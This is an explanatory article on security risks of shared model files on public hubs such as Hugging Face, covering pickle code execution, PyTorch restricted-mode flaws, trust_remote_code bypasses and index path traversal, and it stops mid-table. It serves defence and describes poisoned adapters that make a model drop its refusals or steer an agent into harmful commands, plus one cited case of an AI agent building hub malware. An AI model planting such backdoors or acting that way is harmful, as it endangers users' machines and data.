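# Security risks of sharing adapters, steering vectors and other model files on public hubs

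## What do people share on model hubs, and what happens when a file is loaded?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then run or alter a copy. A model hub is a public site where people upload and download such models, along with smaller files that modify them. Most uploaders are strangers to the people who use their files, and a stranger's file can do harm either by running code on the computer that loads it or by changing how the model behaves without notice to the user.

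Hugging Face, a US company, runs the largest hub. Each model repository there is a folder of files that one account publishes under one name. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned the whole hub on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389 public model repositories. A year earlier, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million. According to Hugging Face (2026), about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular took 49.6% of all downloads, so the number of files on the hub is a poor guide to how many people run any one of them.

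### Why people share changes to models

Training a large model from scratch costs more than most users can afford, so they modify a base model that a company has released. Laufer and colleagues trace four kinds of these derivatives. A fine-tune is a copy of the model that has been trained further. A quantization stores the same weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A merge combines the weights of several models. An adapter adds a small set of extra weights and leaves the base model unchanged. Derivatives multiply quickly. In the 2025 data, IBM's granite-3.1 had 146 of them, some in the fifth generation. For Qwen, Alibaba's model family, Constellation Research cites a 2026 Hugging Face count of 151,448 derivatives.

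Adapters are easy to share because they are small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* that an adapter for Llama-2-7B is about 10 MB, while the model itself is 14 GB. Someone who already has the base model can try a dozen adapters in an afternoon without downloading it again.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes new intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the major models. Hugging Face reports that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. So a good part of what people run has been altered or repackaged by someone other than the company that trained the base model.

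### What a repository holds

No single repository contains every kind of file. One for a complete model usually has weights, a configuration file, a chat template and a description page. An adapter repository can be much barer: an example in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* consists of two files, the larger of them 6.3 MB. (PEFT, for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the company's software library for adapters.)

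The weights take up nearly all the space. They are stored as tensors, which are named blocks of numbers, such as the matrix for one part of one layer. Uploaders split a large model's weights across several files and include a small plain-text index that lists which file holds each tensor.

The configuration file, `config.json`, specifies the model's architecture, meaning the number, width and arrangement of its layers. If the loading software has no built-in version of that architecture, the uploader can add custom code, in ordinary Python files that define the model, and refer to those files in the configuration.

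A chat model also needs a chat template, a short program that converts a conversation into one continuous text and inserts markers that show who is speaking. The model reads this text as word pieces called tokens. Uploaders store the template in `tokenizer_config.json` or in its own file, `chat_template.jinja`.

People also share files made solely to modify another model, here called modification artifacts. The most common is the adapter. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, it consists of a weights file, `adapter_model.safetensors` or `adapter_model.bin`, and a configuration file, `adapter_config.json`. A steering vector is smaller. While a model runs, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the user's software adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction. If the list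 has 4,096 numbers, a vector for one layer takes up 16 kilobytes at 32 bits per number. A hook is a function attached to a layer that can read or change the activations passing through, so sharing a saved hook means sharing code or a stored Python object. Steering vectors and hooks have no customary file layout like the one PEFT gives adapters, so they tend to come with a script or instructions for applying them.

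Uploaders can also describe their model in a model card, a page stored as `README.md`. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models. A model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". People who use an adapter therefore often have less information about it than users of the base model had about theirs.

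### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most adapters are of a type called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model consists mainly of matrices. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA training leaves W frozen and learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. The adapted model then behaves as if W had become

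W' = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a scaling constant that the adapter's maker chooses.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4,096 × 16 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, some of them larger than 4,096 by 4,096, and a rank-16 adapter on all of them holds 41.9 million numbers. At 32 bits per number, the adapter takes up 160 MiB, about a hundredth of the size of the model in its usual 16-bit form.

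However, the product BA has as many entries as W, so a file with under 1% as many numbers as W can change every entry in it. A low rank limits the change to a few independent directions (sixteen in the example), but it doesn't limit how far the weights move along them. That distance depends partly on r and α, which are stored outside the weights file, in `adapter_config.json`, as `r` and `lora_alpha`. Under this formula, anyone who doubles `lora_alpha` in a text editor doubles the adapter's effect on the weights without changing the weights file.

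A user can run the adapter beside the base model or merge the two by computing W' once and saving the result. Merging makes the model slightly faster to run. The merged model is an ordinary set of full-size weights with no separate adapter, and Hugging Face notes that nobody can unmerge it. Someone who downloads the merged copy has to rely on the uploader's account of what went into it.

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories. On 24 November 2026, Kliukovkin listed 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters for seven widely used base models and could read a valid LoRA configuration in 7,051 of them. The median rank was 16. Three quarters of the adapters changed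 all seven matrices in each layer, and the median file for an 8-billion-parameter base was 160 MiB, the same as the figure calculated above. Downloads were uneven here too, with 1% of adapters accounting for 30% of the previous month's total. Ten accounts had contributed 32% of the sample, so these figures partly reflect the habits of those uploaders.

Searches for adapters on a hub often return files that are faulty or made for a different base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) sampled 80 adapters at random from search results for two families of base model, and only six passed its checks for the expected base. Of those that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base model, and a further 18% had weights so close to zero that they could do very little. The hub's search engine probably explains some of the mismatches, since it returns loose matches, but most people would look for adapters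 by searching. Even among adapters for a single base model, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* reports occasional files whose matrices had the wrong shape for the base they named. These faults are almost certainly due to carelessness, but odd or broken files are common enough that a user has little reason to be suspicious of one.

### From the download to the first reply

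Suppose a user loads an adapter for a chat model with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. An ordinary load goes roughly as follows.

1. The user types the name of the adapter's repository. The library downloads `adapter_config.json` and finds the name of the base model in it. The base usually sits in another account's repository, so one typed name brings in files from two uploaders.
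2. From the base model's repository the library reads `config.json` and builds an empty model of the right shape. If the configuration refers to custom code, the library asks for the user's permission, which the user gives through a setting called `trust_remote_code`, and then imports the Python files. Importing them runs them.
3. If the weights are split, the library reads the index file, `model.safetensors.index.json`, to learn which file holds which tensor.
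4. It opens the weight files and copies their numbers into the empty model. Where a repository offers both safetensors and the older pickle format, Transformers by default takes safetensors.
5. It opens `adapter_model.safetensors` and attaches each pair of A and B to the matrix with the matching name.
6. If there is also a steering vector or a saved hook, the user's own script loads it at this point and attaches it to a layer.
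7. The library reads the tokenizer files, which govern how text becomes tokens, and with them the chat template. They come from whichever repository the user names for the purpose, the base model's or the adapter's.
8. The user writes a message. The template turns the conversation into a single text, the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model, with adapter and steering vector in place, produces its reply one token at a time.

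Some of these files are used only once. Custom code, for example, can run during step 2, before the user has typed anything. The adapter and the steering vector are used to compute every token, and the template runs before every reply.

In step 1, the adapter's configuration may not identify the exact base model. It has a field, `revision`, for the model's exact version, but this is empty in Hugging Face's own example. Only the adapter type and the list of matrices to change are required, while the base model's name is merely recommended. A user can therefore receive an adapter without a firm record of the model its maker trained and tested it on.

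The loader does not read the model card, `README.md`, because loading does not require it. People do read the card, but no loading step checks whether its description matches what the weights do.

### Three file formats

People who run models on their own computers often use llama.cpp, or a program such as LM Studio, instead of Transformers. These programs take a single file in the GGUF format, which contains the settings, the chat template and the weights, so opening that file replaces steps 2 to 4 and most of step 7. GGUF dates from August 2023. Safetensors came out in September 2022 as a safer replacement for pickle, Python's built-in way of serializing objects (writing them to a file from which another program can rebuild them).

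| Format | What the file can contain | What happens on reading | Where the chat template sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickle | Numbers, almost any other Python object, and instructions to call Python functions | Python carries out the instructions, which can run code | In a separate file |
| safetensors | Numbers and a description of their layout | The loader copies the numbers, and refuses a file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly | In a separate file |
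| GGUF | Numbers, a table of settings, and the chat template | The loader copies the parts that the header lists and ignores any other bytes | Inside the file |

The table's entries on pickle and safetensors are based on *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), and those on leftover bytes and templates are based on Düzgün. The table shows why an adapter's file extension matters, since `adapter_model.safetensors` and `adapter_model.bin` can hold the same numbers, but the `.bin` version is a pickle file.

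Pickle files are still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. In 21%, pickle was the only format. Uploaders who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so the 44.9% figure overstates how many users open a pickle file.

### A supply chain with two kinds of harm

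A program's software supply chain is the series of people, tools and files it passes through before it runs. The idea applies to models in much the same way. An adapter's supply chain includes the company that trained the base model, perhaps someone who quantized it, the adapter's maker, the maker's training data and software, the hub, and the library that loads the adapter. The user depends on all of these, usually without having met any of the people involved.

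The comparison is weaker for inspection, because a programmer who distrusts a piece of software can, with patience, read its source code, but nobody can tell what a model will do with 41.9 million numbers by reading them.

*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes two different dangers in this supply chain: an attacker can replace a model with malware, and a developer can train a model on poisoned data. Malware harms the machine that loads it. It runs with the user's permissions and can access whatever the user can, including passwords and private documents. The model doesn't need to work at all, and the damage may be complete before its first reply. This is an old problem in computer security, and the usual precautions apply, such as loading the file on an isolated machine that holds no sensitive data.

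Poisoned training data does harm by changing the model's answers. Every file loads correctly and no foreign code runs, but the model may, for example, recommend a product or stop refusing requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Isolating the machine does not protect a person who reads such an answer and believes it. Testers will find the change only if they happen to use a prompt that reveals it.

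The likely harm depends on the kind of file. Pickle files and custom code mainly threaten the machine, whereas a steering vector or an adapter in safetensors format can cause harm only through the model. Chat templates are harder to classify because they are programs, but llama.cpp and similar software run them in a restricted engine with no access to Python, so they can only change the text that the model reads.

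The distinction between files that run code and files that only change a model's output is also less clear for agents, which are models connected to tools such as a command line. An agent turns some of its own text into commands. If an adapter changes what the agent writes, the agent may run a harmful command on the user's machine even though none of the files contained code. Even a careful inspection of the loading step would not detect this, because the harm comes through the model's output.

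## How can opening a weight or adapter file run code?

A pickle file can run code because it consists of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries out these instructions as it reads them. This matters for models because PyTorch, the Python library behind most open-weight models, saves files with pickle by default. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns that pickle is not secure and that a malicious file can run any code its maker chooses. Security researchers have publicised the danger since at least 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues, and attackers have uploaded malicious pickle files to Hugging Face.

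### Pickle as an instruction language

The Python documentation's *pickletools* page describes a tool that lists a pickle file's instructions without running them. For a harmless file that stores the pair (1, 2), the tool lists six instructions.

| Instruction | What Python does |
|---|---|
| PROTO 3 | Notes which version of pickle the file uses |
| BININT1 1 | Puts the number 1 on a stack, a pile of values waiting to be used |
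| BININT1 2 | Puts the number 2 on top of it |
| TUPLE2 | Takes the top two values off, makes a pair of them and puts the pair back |
| BINPUT 0 | Keeps a reference to the pair in case a later instruction needs it |
| STOP | Stops reading and returns the object on top of the stack |

A pickle is "a program for a virtual pickle machine", according to a comment in Python's source code. The language is very limited, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Rebuilding numbers, text and lists takes only simple instructions like the ones above.

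Most more complicated objects belong to a class, which is a programmer's definition of a kind of object and what it can do. Pickle stores only the names of the class and its module, not the class's code, so that a programmer can fix a bug in the class and still load objects saved before the fix. To load the object, Python must therefore find the class by name on the reader's computer and import it. Pickle handles functions the same way.

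A class can also specify a function that Python should call to rebuild its objects. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class with a function that reads weights from disk. When someone loads a saved tensor of this class, one instruction imports the function by name and another puts the name of the weights file on the stack. The REDUCE instruction then calls the function with that name and leaves the result on the stack.

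These steps work with any other function that Python can import, and by default Python does not restrict which functions a file may name. The standard library includes functions that pass a command to the operating system. An attacker can therefore run a command without loops or conditions in pickle, by putting the name of one of these functions and the text of the command in the file. The call happens while the file is being read, before the loading software can check whether the result is a model.

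JSON, the plain-text format of `config.json` and most other configuration files on a hub, has no instruction for importing or calling anything. The Python documentation suggests it as a safer choice for untrusted data. But JSON is poorly suited to storing billions of weights, and by default it cannot represent a programmer's own classes.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a model file saved by PyTorch is normally a ZIP archive that stores each block of raw numbers as a separate entry. Another entry, `data.pkl`, holds the pickle instructions for assembling those blocks into named tensors. This entry is the part of the file that can call functions, though in a large model it is tiny compared with the numbers.

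### PyTorch's restricted mode

A pickle reader can check each name in the file against a list of permitted classes and functions. PyTorch has had such a reader since version 1.13, released in 2022, and the `weights_only` setting turns it on. In this mode, PyTorch imports nothing while reading and calls only the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors and some basic data types.

If a file names anything else, loading stops with an error. According to the error message, the user can continue by adding the function to the permitted list or turning the restriction off, but should do either only if the file comes from a trusted source. Before loading a file, PyTorch can also show which of its functions are not on the permitted list, although this check can miss types that Python builds only during loading.

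The restriction was optional for more than two years, and `torch.load(file)` used ordinary pickle by default. The developers made restricted mode the default in PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers' announcement of the new default, Mikayla Gawarecki cited a recent case at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, where an intern had attacked large training runs by inserting code into saved models. Those files were internal to the company, so files that don't come from a public hub can also be dangerous.

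The new default has no effect where a library's developers explicitly set `weights_only=False`, and some have a practical reason to do so, because restricted mode refuses some widely used files. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file used a function that restricted mode does not permit. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, so a refusal is weak evidence that a file is malicious.

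One of the affected models belongs to flair, a text-analysis library whose developers turned the restriction off so that their models would load. Someone who follows flair's instructions therefore loads files without the restriction, even with a recent version of PyTorch, and has no particular reason to notice.

### Flaws in the restricted mode

In April 2025 the security researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a file could run code even when loaded with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, rates this flaw (CVE-2025-32434) as critical and lists every PyTorch version before 2.6.0 as affected.

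The flaw came from PyTorch's support for an early file format based on tar archives, as Alexander Lent explained in a comment on a Fedora Linux bug report, Hanwate (2025), *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*. PyTorch could open these files only with its unrestricted reader, and it did so even when the programmer had asked for the restriction. Version 2.6.0 added a check that prevents this. It had been out for over two months when the flaw became public, so people who had updated promptly were already protected. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that the flaw was not in the catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks.

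A different kind of flaw followed in January 2026. A crafted file could corrupt the program's memory in restricted mode and potentially run code that way, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. A list of permitted functions does little to prevent this, because the fault lies in how PyTorch handles the file's data. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

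PyTorch's developers have become more cautious about what they promise for restricted mode. At the time of version 2.6, they described it in *SECURITY.md*, the project's security policy, as "secure to our knowledge", while noting that it had a much larger attack surface than safetensors. In October 2025 they added to the documentation that the mode does not stop a file from crashing or overloading the program, and that memory corruption may still be possible. The loading function, *torch.load*, now uses restricted mode by default, but the developers still tell users in its documentation never to load data from an untrusted source.

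That advice is hard to follow on a hub where most uploaders are strangers. Restricted mode is still a large improvement, since an attacker can no longer simply name a function and have PyTorch call it. The remaining risk is a bug in the user's installed version of PyTorch.

### How adapter tools reopened the problem

Adapters are usually safer to open than older full models because Hugging Face's PEFT library saves them as safetensors unless the user chooses otherwise. PEFT can also read adapters in pickle format (`adapter_model.bin`), and since version 0.13.0 in 2024 it has used PyTorch's restricted mode for these files. Some risk remains because training tools often read other files along with the adapter, and some tools use their own code to open the adapter itself.

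Three advisories describe tools that opened such files without enabling the restriction. OSV's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026) concerns PEFT. GitLab's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (2025) concerns ms-swift, a training tool from ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub. OSV's *GHSA-xj56-p8mm-qmxj* (2025) concerns LLaMA-Factory, another open-source training tool.

| Tool | File at fault | Affected versions | Fix | Known use in attacks |
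|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFT | Cache and covariance files used in preparing a new adapter | Up to 0.19.1 on the official record; 0.20.0 has the same code | No fixed version listed as of 3 November 2026 | None on record as of that date |
| ms-swift | `adapter_model.bin` | Up to 3.6.3 | The advisory lists no solution but links to a code change in the project | The advisory reports only a demonstration |
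| LLaMA-Factory | `value_head.bin` | Up to 0.9.3 | The advisory names no fixed version | The advisory reports only a demonstration |

The PEFT flaw is in the code that sets an adapter's starting values. PEFT normally fills the matrix A with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Two alternative methods, CorDA and LoRA-GA, calculate more useful starting values from the base model and some sample data. The calculation is slow, so PEFT can save intermediate results in a cache file and read them back the next time. Colleagues may well share these files to save computing time.

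Corgea, a company that sells code-security tools, found that three calls in PEFT's CorDA and LoRA-GA routines used `torch.load` without the restriction, even though PEFT already had a loading function that switched it on. A malicious cache file could therefore run code on the machine preparing the training run, which often has access to private data and passwords for cloud services. Someone who only loads a finished adapter to chat with a model would not normally use these routines.

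Since version 2.6, PyTorch has applied the `weights_only=True` restriction by default to `torch.load` calls that don't set `weights_only`, so this flaw mainly affects people who use an older version or have changed the default through a system setting. The official record makes the flaw look broader because it states that calls without `weights_only=True` perform full unpickling. The record's version range is also doubtful, since it goes back to PEFT 0.6.0, while Hugging Face's release notes show that CorDA was only added in 0.15.0, in March 2025.

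The range of affected versions may also end too early, because Corgea found the same three calls in version 0.20.0 and in the development code at the time of its review. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026), a page that tracks the flaw, still listed no fixed version on 3 November 2026. It also listed no known attacks or public attack code, and a 0.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

The ms-swift case is closer to everyday use, because the dangerous file is the adapter itself. The person who reported it uploaded a malicious adapter to ModelScope and entered its name in ms-swift's web interface, and the tool downloaded it. When the reporter started a second training job that used the downloaded copy, opening the file ran a harmless test command. The demonstration required a PyTorch version older than 2.6, and ms-swift accepted any version from 2.0 onwards.

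LLaMA-Factory could run code from a file that many users would not know it had fetched. A value head is a small extra layer that turns a language model's internal numbers into a score. Developers use one in reward modelling, where they train a model to rate answers. When a user chose an adapter for this kind of training, LLaMA-Factory also fetched `value_head.bin` from the adapter's Hugging Face repository and opened it without asking for the restriction. As with ms-swift, this ran code only on PyTorch versions older than 2.6, which the tool still accepted. Code from the repository could therefore run even if the user had checked that the adapter itself was in safetensors format.

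The LLaMA-Factory advisory also describes an attack on the owner of a shared server. Someone with access to the tool's web interface could enter the name of a malicious repository and run commands on the server. The flaw's severity score of 8.3 out of 10 is based on an attacker who has limited access and doesn't rely on anyone else's mistake. The other two flaws score 8.8 but require a user to load the file.

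In each case, a safe way to open the file already existed, but one part of the program did not use it. This mistake is easy to make and hard to notice because an unrestricted call opens a harmless file just as well as a restricted one. Developers can also miss some calls when they correct the mistake. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, a program for running models, needed a follow-up change in May 2026, *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, to fix two calls that an earlier correction had missed. At least one of them was in code that generates test data, where the risk is probably small.

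Adding `weights_only=True` to the faulty calls is not a complete fix. These flaws mainly affect PyTorch versions before 2.6, and in all of those versions CVE-2025-32434 lets a crafted file bypass the restriction. Updating PyTorch deals with both problems, and version 2.10.0 or later also fixes the memory flaw.

Users who can't check every library can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`. This forces restricted mode for every `torch.load` call, even where the programmer turned it off. Some legitimate models, such as flair's, may then fail to load. The setting doesn't affect programs that call Python's pickle module directly, as some tools for sharing steering vectors do.

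### Adapters stored only as safetensors

Opening an adapter stored only as safetensors with a correct loader does not run code in this way. The file contains no function names or instructions, so the loader doesn't need a list of permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have examined the format. A loader could still contain an ordinary programming error, such as one that corrupts memory, but an attacker would have to find it first.

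The safetensors format protects only the file that uses it. The user's tool may still open a leftover pickle copy in the same repository, or a separate file such as `value_head.bin`, so it is worth checking the repository's file list before downloading. The extensions `.bin`, `.pt` and `.pth` usually mean that a file contains pickle.

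## What can configuration files, index files and chat templates do?

A repository whose weights are all in safetensors format can still harm the person who loads it. The loading software also reads several small text files, and in 2026 security researchers reported flaws that could let these files make the software run a stranger's code or open files elsewhere on the user's disk. A chat template can also harm users by changing a model's answers, even when the weights are identical to those the original developer released.

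### Permission to run custom code

A configuration file can't run anything by itself, so the danger comes from how the loading software handles its entries, such as the one that refers to custom Python files. A model may need these files if its developers invented a component, such as a new way of representing word order. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that without these files, every user would have to rebuild the component by hand.

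The `trust_remote_code` setting lets the user permit a repository's custom code to run. It is off by default, and loading a model that needs custom code then stops with an error. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) shows that in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, the error message links to the code so that the user can read it before turning the setting on. The setting is meant to prevent a repository's code from running unless the user agrees to it.

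Few models need this permission. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. This is probably an overestimate, because they counted any repository with a file called `__init__.py`, a common name in Python projects. But the repositories with custom code include some prominent models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so a user who never turns the setting on has to do without some well-known models or wait for Transformers to support them directly.

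Most of the custom code looks ordinary. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a program that searches Python code for insecure habits, and it flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its warnings concerned `assert` statements, which check a programmer's assumptions and are rarely dangerous. A search for known malware patterns mostly matched harmless file formats. But a single malicious repository can harm a user who has turned the setting on. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes one whose configuration pointed to a program for stealing passwords.

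Many developers don't understand what this setting allows. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about it and its equivalent on PyTorch Hub, a smaller model hub. Some developers thought turning it on only let the library load descriptive data, and others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model. The researchers also compared five hubs and found none that isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine during loading.

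Reading the code first does not fully protect a user, because the uploader can change it afterwards. Zaban and Shani found that some parts of Transformers checked one version of a repository and then fetched the code from a newer one if the uploader had changed it in between. The library printed a warning but ran the new code anyway. Users can reduce this risk by specifying the exact version they have read.

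### How a configuration entry could fetch outside code

The most serious of the 2026 flaws, CVE-2026-4372, let a repository run code even when `trust_remote_code` was off. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traces it through four steps in Transformers.

1. The library copied every entry in `config.json` into its own configuration object, apart from a few that it handled separately. It did this even for entries whose names marked them as internal settings, which only the library's own code was supposed to change.
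2. One of these internal settings selected the code for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others.
3. Since March 2025 the library had been able to download faster versions of this code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. An uploader could use the internal setting to name a kernel repository of their own.
4. The library downloaded that repository as a Python package and imported it, which ran the code inside. It did not check `trust_remote_code` first.

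The user saw no warning, and the model could load and work normally. The library treated text from a stranger's file as if its own developers had written it.

Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal setting when it saved a configuration, and replaced the public version of that setting with the user's choice when it read one. But it did not remove the internal setting when reading a configuration, which caused the flaw. Pluto Security compares this to a flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode a year earlier, where a neighbouring piece of code also ignored a safety setting.

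The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that had the optional `kernels` package. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0. The narrower range comes from Pluto Security and is more convincing, because Pluto Security identified the change that introduced the flaw and Transformers could not download kernels before version 4.50.0.

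Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face fixed it in Transformers 5.3.0, released on 4 March. Transformers now ignores two internal settings when it reads a configuration file. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings, because a list of forbidden settings protects users only if the developers have thought of every dangerous one.

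Most users had little chance to learn how urgent the update was. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a line about routine kernel fixes and gave no severity rating. The official record appeared on 24 May, and Pluto Security announced its findings on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

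### How many people were exposed?

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix, a number SiliconANGLE repeated. This greatly overstates the exposure, because the flaw worked only with the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period.

Even the 1.7 million figure doesn't measure how many people were at risk, because automated systems often download the same package again for every test, while a company may copy one download to many servers. Some of the `kernels` downloads probably went to machines with an older, unaffected version of Transformers. Even with both packages installed, a user had to load a malicious model for the attack to work. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but does not report anyone using it against real users.

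Pluto Security argues that the need for `kernels` "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because people install the package on powerful servers that often hold cloud passwords and private data. The flaw is serious on those servers, but the requirement clearly reduced the number of exposed machines, probably by a large factor. However, weekly downloads of `kernels` rose from about 30,000 to 270,000 during the period, so a later fix would have left many more people exposed.

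### Other ways around the setting

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a second, simpler flaw, in how Transformers loaded LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images. Transformers had to load a second configuration for this model, and for that step it read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded file. An uploader could therefore permit remote code to run even if the user had explicitly refused it. The record lists only version 5.2.0 as affected.

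Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran published details of three flaws in Diffusers on 27 July 2026. Diffusers checked for custom code in one part of the program and loaded it in another, and the two parts sometimes gave different results.

In CVE-2026-44827, Diffusers' loading code built a file name from a setting the user had left empty. If the repository contained a file with that name, Diffusers ran it, although the earlier check had not recognised it as custom code. CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases reported by another researcher. In one, the user took a model from one repository and custom code from another, and Diffusers looked for the code only in the first repository. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, and Diffusers skipped the check.

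CVE-2026-45804 was a timing flaw in Diffusers, which downloaded the configuration, checked it, and then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. An uploader could add custom code between the two downloads, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests. Targeting a particular user this way would be very hard, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make brief changes until one coincided with somebody's download.

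A fix had been available for almost three months when these details appeared. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code. This is better than fixing each case separately, because Diffusers now checks the same code it is about to run.

One failure of the setting saved code to disk without running it. In September 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). Transformers could save a Python file from a repository before asking for permission, and the file stayed on the disk if the user refused. The note, as revised on 24 September, lists versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 as affected and 5.17.0 as fixed.

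CERT/CC warned that Transformers might run the saved file later, while loading a model that the user did trust. Hugging Face disputes this because the file's location includes a 40-character code for the exact version of its repository, so another repository can't use the same location. Hugging Face also rejects the US government's severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and proposes 4.3. The lower score seems better supported, since Transformers still prompted for permission before running the file.

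The setting also doesn't cover every use of a downloaded configuration. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a tool that converts saved models from another format. The tool ran part of the model's configuration as Python code without checking it first. Only people who converted a malicious model with this tool were at risk, a much smaller group than those who load models in the usual way.

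### Searching for malicious configurations

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many configuration files on a hub are malicious in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*. They collected the names of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories and searched the configuration files for three kinds of risk: entries that refer to files on the user's computer, to websites, or to other repositories.

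A simple search for suspicious words and patterns flagged 13,091 repositories for files, 1,324 for websites and 35,761 for other repositories. Most of these flags probably have an innocent explanation. For example, the search for other repositories flagged a configuration if it named a repository other than its own, and a fine-tuned model's configuration often still names the base model.

Ding and colleagues then ran ConfigScan on 1,000 of the flagged repositories. This tool uses a language model to read each configuration together with the instructions on its description page. ConfigScan classified two of the repositories as risky. The researchers checked the results by hand and agreed that the other 998 were harmless.

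The paper's abstract refers to "thousands of suspicious repositories", but its sample suggests that nearly all are false alarms. If 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 flags were justified, about 100 repositories would be risky, though this estimate is unreliable because it is based on only two cases. Even these two may not have been real attacks. Both repositories were called RagRetriever, and one belonged to an account named HuggingWorm, a name that sounds more like a security demonstration than an attempt to deceive.

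Ding and colleagues describe another danger in Transformers, which included a document-retrieval component that opened pickle files. A configuration file could direct this component to a pickle file in another repository, so a text file with no code in it could lead the user's machine to open that pickle file.

### How an index file can point outside the model's folder

If an uploader has split a model's weights across four files, the loader uses the index file to find which of them contains a given matrix, such as one in the first layer.

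1. The loader looks up the tensor's name, such as `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`, in the index.
2. Beside it, the loader finds a file name, such as `model-00001-of-00004.safetensors`.
3. It adds the file name to the location of the model's folder and opens the file there.
4. It reads the tensor from that file and copies the numbers into the model.

The uploader writes the index and can replace a file name with any text, including a path to a different folder. A safe loader checks in step 3 that the resulting path is still inside the model's folder. Three Hugging Face libraries did not check this, a type of mistake known as path traversal.

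The security company VulnCheck describes the first case in *Diffusers Path Traversal via weight_map Arbitrary File Read*. OSV's *CVE-2026-69112* (2026) concerns Accelerate, a library for running large models on several processors, and OSV's *CVE-2026-75104* (2026) concerns Transformers.

| Library | Flaw | Affected versions | What a malicious index could do | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
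| Diffusers | CVE-2026-65920 | Up to 0.39.0 | Make the library read safetensors files outside the model's folder | 5.3 |
| Accelerate | CVE-2026-69112 | Up to 1.14.0 | Make the library read files outside the folder, or wait forever | 6.9 |
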